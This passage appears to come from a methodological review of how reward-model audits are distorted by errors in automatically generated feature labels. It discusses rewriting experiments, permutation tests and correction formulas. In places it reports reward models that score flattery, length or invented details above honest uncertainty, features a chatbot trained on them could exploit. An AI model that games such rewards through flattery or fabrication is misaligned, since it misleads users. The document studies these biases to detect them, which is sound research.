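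The published examples include such failures. For one answer about a Bible story, the original, its "unhelpful" rewrite and the "helpful" rewrite of that rewrite all scored exactly 0.15391, which suggests that GPT-4o changed nothing. In hh-rlhf, neutral questions have no clear sentiment to reverse, and GPT-4o turned a question about folding clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues judge whether rewrites succeeded by reading them, and leave more formal validation to future work.

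Rewriting still helps a lot when a feature is rare. When 1% of responses flatter, false positives cut the earlier labeler's attenuation factor to 0.137. A rewriter avoids this problem because it creates one flattering and one unflattering version of every response, however rare flattery is. Errors in the starting labels also do little harm in RATE. If a response labeled unflattering already flatters, the first rewrite leaves it flattering and the second removes the flattery, so comparing the two rewrites is still valid. With only one rewrite, the auditor would compare two flattering versions.

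To correct for rewrites that fail to add or remove flattery as instructed, the auditor can have coders who don't know the instructions check both versions of a random sample of pairs for flattery. Suppose 90% of the versions meant to flatter do so, as do 15% of the others. The auditor then divides the average difference in reward by the difference between these rates, 0.75, which 200 pairs would determine to within about 4% (one standard error). The result is an instrumental-variable estimate of flattery's effect on the reward, with the instruction as the instrument. This works if the instruction affects the reward only through flattery and the failures aren't concentrated in responses where flattery has an unusually large effect.

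Many auditors would instead ask a language model which rewrites worked and drop the rest, which can create a false effect. Suppose flattery has no effect on the reward. In 30% of pairs, the version meant to flatter happens to be more polished and scores a point higher. In another 30%, it is less polished and scores a point lower. The average difference across all pairs is zero. If the labeler mistakes polish for flattery and approves 90% of the pairs where the flattering version is more polished, 60% of those where it is less polished, and 75% of the remaining pairs, the approved pairs show a false flattery effect of 0.12 points.

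*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on such checks. In its test on 50 response pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote the responses and was one of two judges of the results. When the rewriter was directly instructed to add or remove a behavior, GPT-5-mini scored its own additions 9.38 out of 10 and its removals 7.97. The other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored them 9.44 and 8.43. If removal really is harder, side effects probably also depend on whether a behavior is added or removed, contrary to RATE's first assumption. When the rewriter was first given the exact passages to edit, all the scores rose above 9.

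High scores like these don't guarantee that a rewrite changes only the intended attribute. In one of their examples, the rewriter added a request for clarification to a confused answer about waves on land by replacing the answer's final question, "Are there water waves on the moon?" The reward rose by 2.5 points, but we can't tell how much of the rise came from adding a useful question and how much from deleting a strange one.

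### SEAL's rewriting test

Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of hh-rlhf, about 1,600 pairs. The trained reward model scored the human-preferred response higher in 74% of pairs before rewriting and 71% after. To find out why, they had the rewritten text relabeled for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment. They then tested which label changes predicted that the reward model would switch from agreeing with the human to disagreeing.

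Only sentiment was statistically significant. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the preferred response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive. Revel and colleagues conclude that the reward model is vulnerable to subtle changes in tone.

The drop in accuracy is better evidence than the explanation, because calculating it takes only the reward scores and the human choices, with no feature labels. It shows that rewording can change the ranking, which isn't surprising when the two responses in a pair have such similar rewards. But the test didn't deliberately vary sentiment as an experiment would, because the prompt asked Mistral to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the "meaning, intent and intensity" of every sentence. Any measured change in sentiment was therefore an accident or a labeling error, and the analysis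 is again a regression on automatic labels.

The same labeler judged the text before and after rewriting, and its sentiment labels were among the least stable when other models repeated the task. Suppose rewriting changes a feature in 2% of responses, and the labeler makes independent mistakes on 5% of texts. It would then record a change in 11% of responses, and five out of six of these changes would be false. The real proportion of false changes is probably lower, because a labeler tends to repeat its mistakes on nearly identical text. False changes would make real effects harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result for eloquence or coherence is weak evidence that these features have no effect.

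Revel and colleagues analyzed only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, and they checked that the original and rewritten texts had similar embeddings. Neither precaution tests whether the sentiment labels were right, and a small edit like changing "able" to "unable" might hardly affect an embedding.

### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) avoids feature labels by testing how stable a reward model's rankings are. It applies ten kinds of change to the chat portion of a standard benchmark. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the responses, for example by substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them.

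For each pair, they calculate the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins, before and after the change. The drop in this probability is one observation, so each pair serves as its own control. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as an equal rise. The test therefore flips the signs of the observed drops at random many times, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one:

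p = (number of such results + 1) / (number of random repetitions + 1)

The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. Ten tests per model would produce some false positives, so the method also includes a procedure to limit their share of the findings.

Of 26 reward models, 22 became significantly less confident after translation and 20 after synonym substitution, but only four after lengthening. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed on both prompt and response changes, although their results table marks significant drops of both kinds for only 15. They also used ten of the reward models, five with low risk and five with high risk, to train chatbots with and without such changes in the training data. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the chatbot trained on changed data did against the one trained on unchanged data (rank correlation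 −0.88). Choosing only low-risk and high-risk models probably makes this correlation stronger than it would be among typical models.

These results don't show whether a reward model rewards length. The paper defines a change as applying to both responses in a pair, so a length bonus that both receive equally cancels out. The test also treats the originally preferred response as the better one after the change. If a translation garbles that response, the reward model should become less confident in it, but the permutation test will count the drop as a vulnerability because it guards only against chance.

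### Which question is the auditor asking?

A regression on natural responses describes how rewards differ between responses that have a feature and responses that don't. A rewriting experiment estimates how adding or removing the feature changes the reward. The two results can differ even when the labels and rewrites are perfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward rises with length when the extra words are informative. A regression that omits informativeness includes that increase in the length coefficient, while an experiment that only pads responses leaves it out.

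The experiment comes closer to testing whether a chatbot could raise its score by adding flattery, while the regression comes closer to showing which responses in a dataset score well. Neither predicts exactly what training will do, and Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a chatbot trained with that model.

Natural responses are also more realistic than rewritten ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used RATE's double rewrites. In one of its examples of added length, a short sentence about exercise becomes one that recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so the rewrite also adds information and jargon. People preferred structured responses substantially more strongly in the paper's edited pairs than in ordinary training data, but their preference for jargon was weaker. The paper suggests that people notice a feature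 more when it is isolated.

Rewriting responses is cheap. Reber et al. paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice. At that price, rewriting 2,000 responses twice for each of SEAL's 15 features would cost about $72. If the differences in reward had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each estimate would have a standard error of 0.03 points. He et al. still object to repeating the rewrites for every attribute and every new example, and instead train a model to propose explanations directly.

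Human checking takes far more work. Coders would need to make 6,000 judgments just to check whether the intended change occurred in 200 pairs per feature, fewer than the 15,000 needed to correct SEAL's regression with 500 pairs. If they also checked every rewrite for side effects on the other 14 features, they would need to make 90,000. That check is practical for an auditor studying one or two features, so rewriting suits a focused question about flattery better than a broad survey of what a reward model rewards.

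## Which claims about reward models survive label error?

All the corrections need some information about how often the labels are wrong, and published audits such as SEAL rarely provide it. Some of their claims may hold anyway, because label error distorts the size of an effect more easily than its sign. The table lists six claims that auditors make, with the conditions for each:

| Claim | When it holds |
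|---|---|
| The model rewards this feature | Errors are nondifferential, and the labels of correlated features are accurate |
| The model ignores this feature | The same, and the confidence interval is still narrow after division by the lowest plausible attenuation factor |
| This feature matters more than that one | The gap between the coefficients is too large for a difference in label quality to explain |
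| The effect has this size | The auditor has corrected it with a validation sample |
| Style matters after controlling for quality | The quality labels are more reliable than a threshold the auditor can calculate |
| One reward model rewards this feature more than another does | Both models scored the same labeled responses, errors are nondifferential, and the other labels are accurate |

### Does the model reward the feature?

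With one feature and nondifferential error, the attenuation factor multiplies the true effect, so an effect of zero stays zero. A test at the 5% level therefore still has a 5% false positive rate, however bad the labels are.

Label error does reduce the test's power. Suppose flattery adds 0.5 points to the reward, 10% of responses flatter, and the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 correctly labeled responses, an auditor would detect the effect 66% of the time. With the earlier labeler (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95), the auditor would detect it 36% of the time. Labeling about 2.2 times as many responses would make up the loss. If only 1% of responses flattered, it would take about ten times as many.

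In an audit with several features, a feature with no effect can get a significant coefficient because another label is noisy. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe a widespread misconception that misclassification only makes findings more conservative. This misconception comes from the one-feature case.

Errors in a feature's own label don't cause this problem. If the reward model ignores flattery and the audit measures every other feature exactly, the flattery coefficient is zero on average, even with poor flattery labels. Westfall and Yarkoni find that the false-positive rate stays at 5% when the control variable contains no error or is unrelated to either the outcome or the feature under test. Otherwise the rate is higher and grows with the sample size. Before trusting a significant coefficient on flattery, an auditor should check how accurately helpfulness, and anything else that tends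 to accompany flattery, was labeled.

Two labels can both have significant coefficients even if the model rewards only one quality. Suppose the labels for helpfulness and coherence are both noisy measures of a single quality that adds 1 point to the reward per standard deviation. If each label has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, each gets a coefficient of 0.38, because each carries information about the quality that the other misses.

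Findings close to the threshold for statistical significance deserve the most suspicion. *Large Language Model Hacking* used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by hiding a real effect than by producing a false one. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. These tests used the labels as outcomes rather than features, so the percentages don't carry over to audits.

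### Does the model ignore the feature?

A coefficient near zero can mean that the feature doesn't affect the model's scores or that the labels are too noisy to show its effect. The auditor can use the confidence interval to distinguish these explanations after dividing both ends by the attenuation factor.

Suppose 1% of 50,000 responses are flattering, and the naive estimate of flattery's effect on reward is exactly zero, with a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.08. The attenuation factor for such a rare feature was 0.137, and correcting for it widens the interval to −0.55 to 0.55. The evidence that flattery doesn't matter is therefore much weaker than the naive interval suggests. The corrected interval includes a bonus of 0.55 points, which would let a flattering response beat an otherwise equal one 63% of the time.

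Ivey and colleagues' null result for the clarity of interview answers is more robust to label error. The 95% interval for the coefficient was −0.03 to 0.04. Clarity had the lowest agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters of any measure (0.61), and even that figure may be too high, because Ivey and colleagues balanced the validation sample to have equal numbers of each rating. If we assume a reliability of only 0.3, the interval widens to about −0.11 to 0.12. The coefficient on relevance was 0.92 before any correction, so clarity matters much less than relevance unless errors in other ratings are masking clarity's effect.

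Those other ratings can change the coefficient even on a feature that a script measures. In one of the reruns with reworded prompts, the coefficient on average surprisal, the study's other null result, became significantly negative. The rerun changed only the ratings of the other features and the outcome, not the surprisal values.

If a label barely tracks the feature it is named after, a null result for the label is not evidence about the feature. In Chen and colleagues' regression of human ratings, a one-standard-deviation increase in caution phrases was associated with a rating only 0.05 points higher on a 100-point scale. But caution phrases barely track safety, so people may still care a lot about it.

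### Which feature matters more, and by how much?

Each feature has its own attenuation factor, so label error can reverse a ranking even when every coefficient has the right sign. Suppose flattery adds 2 points and refusal adds 0.5. If flattery is rare and has a factor of 0.137, while refusals are easy to recognize and have a factor of 0.95, the audit reports 0.27 for flattery and 0.48 for refusal. In general,

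true effect of A / true effect of B = (naive A / naive B) × (factor of B / factor of A)

Rankings therefore favor features that are common and easy to label. Length had the largest coefficient in the study by Chen and colleagues, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. Part of its lead may come from how the features were measured, since most of the other qualities had only weak proxies.

Claims about the size of an effect are the least secure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared measures that different providers' language models produced for accounting and finance research. With every provider, the coefficient on sentiment was positive and significant and the one on uncertainty was negative and significant, but their sizes varied substantially. For other measures, such as climate risk and management clarity, even the sign or significance depended on the provider. An auditor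 who has compared several labelers but has no validation sample may be able to defend the sign of an effect, but shouldn't report the measured size as an estimate of the true effect.

With one yes-or-no feature and nondifferential error, the true effect is at least as large in magnitude as the naive estimate, apart from sampling error. With several features or differential error, the naive estimate can be too large.

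### Does style matter after controlling for quality?

This claim depends on the quality labels even if the audit measures style perfectly, as the earlier example of a false preference for length showed. An auditor can reverse the calculation in that example to find how noisy the helpfulness labels would have to be to explain the whole length coefficient.

Suppose an audit reports coefficients of 1.00 for helpfulness and 0.20 for length, and the true features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Error in the helpfulness labels lowers the helpfulness coefficient and adds 0.5 times that drop to the length coefficient. If length has no true effect, the helpfulness coefficient must have dropped by 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40, from a true value of 1.40. Classical error causes a drop of that size when the helpfulness labels have a reliability of 0.77. The reward model favors length if the labels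 are more reliable than that and penalizes it if they are less reliable. If the audit had instead reported 0.60 for length, the true length effect would be positive at any reliability above 0.53.

The threshold is easy to report, and it lets readers see how accurate the quality labels need to be. SEAL makes a comparable claim, that the reward model gives more eloquent responses higher scores when helpfulness and coherence are held constant. This claim is harder to check because the labels for all three features contain errors.

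### Comparing two reward models

If two reward models score the same responses and the audit uses the same labels for both, a single feature has the same attenuation factor in both regressions. Write λ for the factor and β for the true effects in models A and B:

naive A / naive B = λβ(A) / λβ(B) = β(A) / β(B)

The factor λ cancels in the ratio of the coefficients, so the auditor can estimate that ratio without a validation sample. The estimated difference between the coefficients is still too small, because λ multiplies it.

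In SEAL, the eloquence coefficient fell by 42% after training on hh-rlhf, from 1.40 to 0.81. If eloquence were the only feature and its label errors were nondifferential, the true coefficient would have fallen by the same percentage. The harmlessness coefficient rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the same assumptions, the change of sign is also real, but its size is uncertain. If label error had halved both coefficients, the true change would be 5.9 points instead of 2.9.

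A ratio between models also depends on the scale of their scores, because doubling the spread of one model's scores doubles all its coefficients. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* handles this by expressing every reward model's scores in standard deviations on one shared set of responses. Another solution is to compare two features within each model first. In SEAL, the ratio of the helpfulness coefficient to the eloquence coefficient was 0.56 before training and 1.33 afterward, an increase by a factor of 2.4. The score scale and the two attenuation factors cancel out of this figure.

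*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also compares reward models using shared labels. The reward models were built on different base models, trained on the same preference data and matched for accuracy. Chatbots were then asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and similar items, and a language model labeled whether each answer invented details. The reward model built on Qwen scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, depending on which chatbot had answered. The one built on Llama showed no such preference on the Qwen chatbot's answers. Random errors in the shared labels could shrink the score gap for both reward models but couldn't remove it for only one. A manual check of 50 labels in these experiments found one borderline error.

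*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* avoids both automatic labels and score scales. It gave ten reward models the same one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and compared how each model ranked words that experts had already coded. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. The method works well for single words, but experts can't code every full response in advance.

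When an audit includes several features, label error can distort the ratios. Suppose two reward models both have a true length effect of 0.20, but the true helpfulness effect is 1 for model A and 2 for model B. With the earlier helpfulness labels (reliability 0.6, correlation with length 0.5), the estimated length coefficients are 0.44 for A and 0.67 for B. Model B appears to reward length about 1.5 times as much as model A, although the true effects are equal. The ratio for helpfulness is still correct because helpfulness is the only mislabeled feature.

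The 42% fall in SEAL's eloquence premium could therefore partly reflect a change in how the model rewards helpfulness or harmlessness. Differential error, as in the earlier example of polish, can make the coefficients differ even if the two models reward each listed feature identically.

### How wrong would SEAL's labels have to be?

Harmlessness has a coefficient of 2.09 in the trained reward model, and eloquence has 0.81. If we treat each feature separately and assume nondifferential error, harmlessness really matters more unless eloquence's attenuation factor is below 0.81 / 2.09 = 0.39 of harmlessness's. The same division gives a threshold for other rankings:

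| Ranking in SEAL | Reverses if | Share of wrong labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness above eloquence, after training | Eloquence's factor is below 0.39 of harmlessness's | 25% of eloquence labels |
| Harmlessness above helpfulness, after training | Helpfulness's factor is below 0.51 of harmlessness's | 19% of helpfulness labels |
| Helpfulness above eloquence, after training | Eloquence's factor is below 0.75 of helpfulness's | 10% of eloquence labels |
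| Eloquence above helpfulness, before training | Helpfulness's factor is below 0.56 of eloquence's | 17% of helpfulness labels |

The last column assumes that the other feature's labels are perfect, that false positives and missed cases are equally common, and that the audit doesn't compare responses within pairs. SEAL does compare responses within pairs, which usually means fewer errors are needed to reverse a ranking. If the true eloquence of paired responses has a correlation of 0.5 and the label errors are independent, wrong eloquence labels for 16% of responses, rather than 25%, would be enough to reverse the first ranking.

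We can also compare the thresholds with published agreement statistics. When a labeler marks the right share of responses as having a yes-or-no feature, the attenuation factor equals Cohen's kappa between the automatic and reference labels, again before any loss from pairing. If the harmlessness labels are perfect, the first threshold corresponds to a kappa of 0.39 for eloquence. In the studies described earlier, labelers agreed with humans on capitulation under pressure at a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47, so kappas near this threshold occur for subjective features.

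In SEAL's stability check, some labelers' eloquence labels were uncorrelated with each other. The eloquence factor could therefore be far below 0.39 if gpt-4-turbo's labels are the inaccurate ones, or high if the smaller models' labels are. Labelers agreed much more on harmlessness, but that doesn't guarantee a high factor because only about 8% of responses were labeled harmful. If gpt-4-turbo correctly flagged 80% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the harmlessness factor would be about 0.40. The eloquence factor would then have to be below 0.16 to reverse the ranking.

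Harmlessness probably matters more than eloquence in the trained model, but the evidence is not strong. The evidence that helpfulness matters more than eloquence is much weaker, since a modest difference in label quality could reverse that ranking. Before training, eloquence ranked first, and this result looks more reliable. Eloquence led even though its labels were less stable, and if they are also less accurate, correcting for label error would widen its lead.

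All of this depends on treating the features separately, which SEAL's 15-feature regression doesn't justify. The true factors are also unknown. Ludwig and colleagues point out that researchers can't assess the errors in a language model's output without a validation sample. The thresholds can identify which rankings would be easiest to overturn, but human labels are needed to determine whether any of them is wrong.

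### A corrected coefficient is still not a causal effect

Correcting label errors doesn't remove confounding. SEAL's regression, for example, has no measure of length, so its coefficients may include some of the reward for length even if every label is right.

Suppose helpfulness itself adds 0.6 points to a response's score, and helpful responses score another 0.4 points higher because they are longer. Perfect labels would give a coefficient of 1.0. If random label error multiplies that coefficient by 0.6, the naive estimate is 0.6, which happens to equal the causal effect. A successful correction raises the estimate to 1.0, which correctly measures how much higher helpful responses score but overstates by 0.4 points what a chatbot would gain by making a response more helpful without making it longer.

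An auditor who wants the causal effect has to add length and other likely confounders to the regression, or run a rewriting experiment like the one by Reber and colleagues. Measuring length doesn't require a labeler, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### What an audit should report

Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, only 19% stated explicitly that the classifier mislabeled some texts and might introduce measurement error. An audit of a reward model should give readers enough information to judge how much such errors matter. For the invented audit of 50,000 responses, with 10% flattery and 500 randomly chosen responses checked by coders, the report could look like this:

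| What to report | Flattery |
|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 1.23 points (95% interval 1.18 to 1.29) |
| Corrected estimate, from Predict-Then-Debias | 2.00 points (1.55 to 2.45) |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95, PPV 0.64, NPV 0.98 |
| Test for differential error | Correlation of 0.02 between label errors and unexplained reward (−0.07 to 0.11), enough to shift the naive estimate by −0.3 to 0.5 points |
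| What would overturn the claim that the model rewards flattery | Wrongly marked responses scoring about 3.2 points above correctly unmarked ones |

An audit should report the naive and corrected estimates side by side so that readers can see how much the result depends on the correction. An audit of several features needs the error rates for each one and the published validation sample described earlier.

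The right figure for the last row depends on the claim. For a ranking, it is the share of wrong labels that would reverse the order. For a claim about style, it is the reliability of the quality labels at which the style effect disappears. Random error in a single label can't create the flattery effect, so the table gives the amount of differential error that would. The auditor can check whether a gap of 3.2 points is realistic by computing the average reward of the roughly 22 false positives expected among the 500 checked responses.

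Besides fixing the labeler and prompt in advance, auditors should report every combination they tried, as *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends. A researcher who picked from the models the paper tested and a handful of reworded prompts could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

The wording of a claim should also match its evidence. According to Revel and colleagues, their main coefficient implies that "harmless text has a reward 2.09 points higher than harmful text". Without a validation sample, a more accurate version would be:

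In hh-rlhf, responses that gpt-4-turbo labeled harmless scored 2.09 points higher than those it labeled harmful, when we compared responses to the same prompt and held 14 other labels constant. We have not measured how accurate these labels are, so the difference between responses that are actually harmless and harmful could be larger or smaller. We also did not control for length, and the difference does not estimate how much a response's score would rise if it were made harmless.
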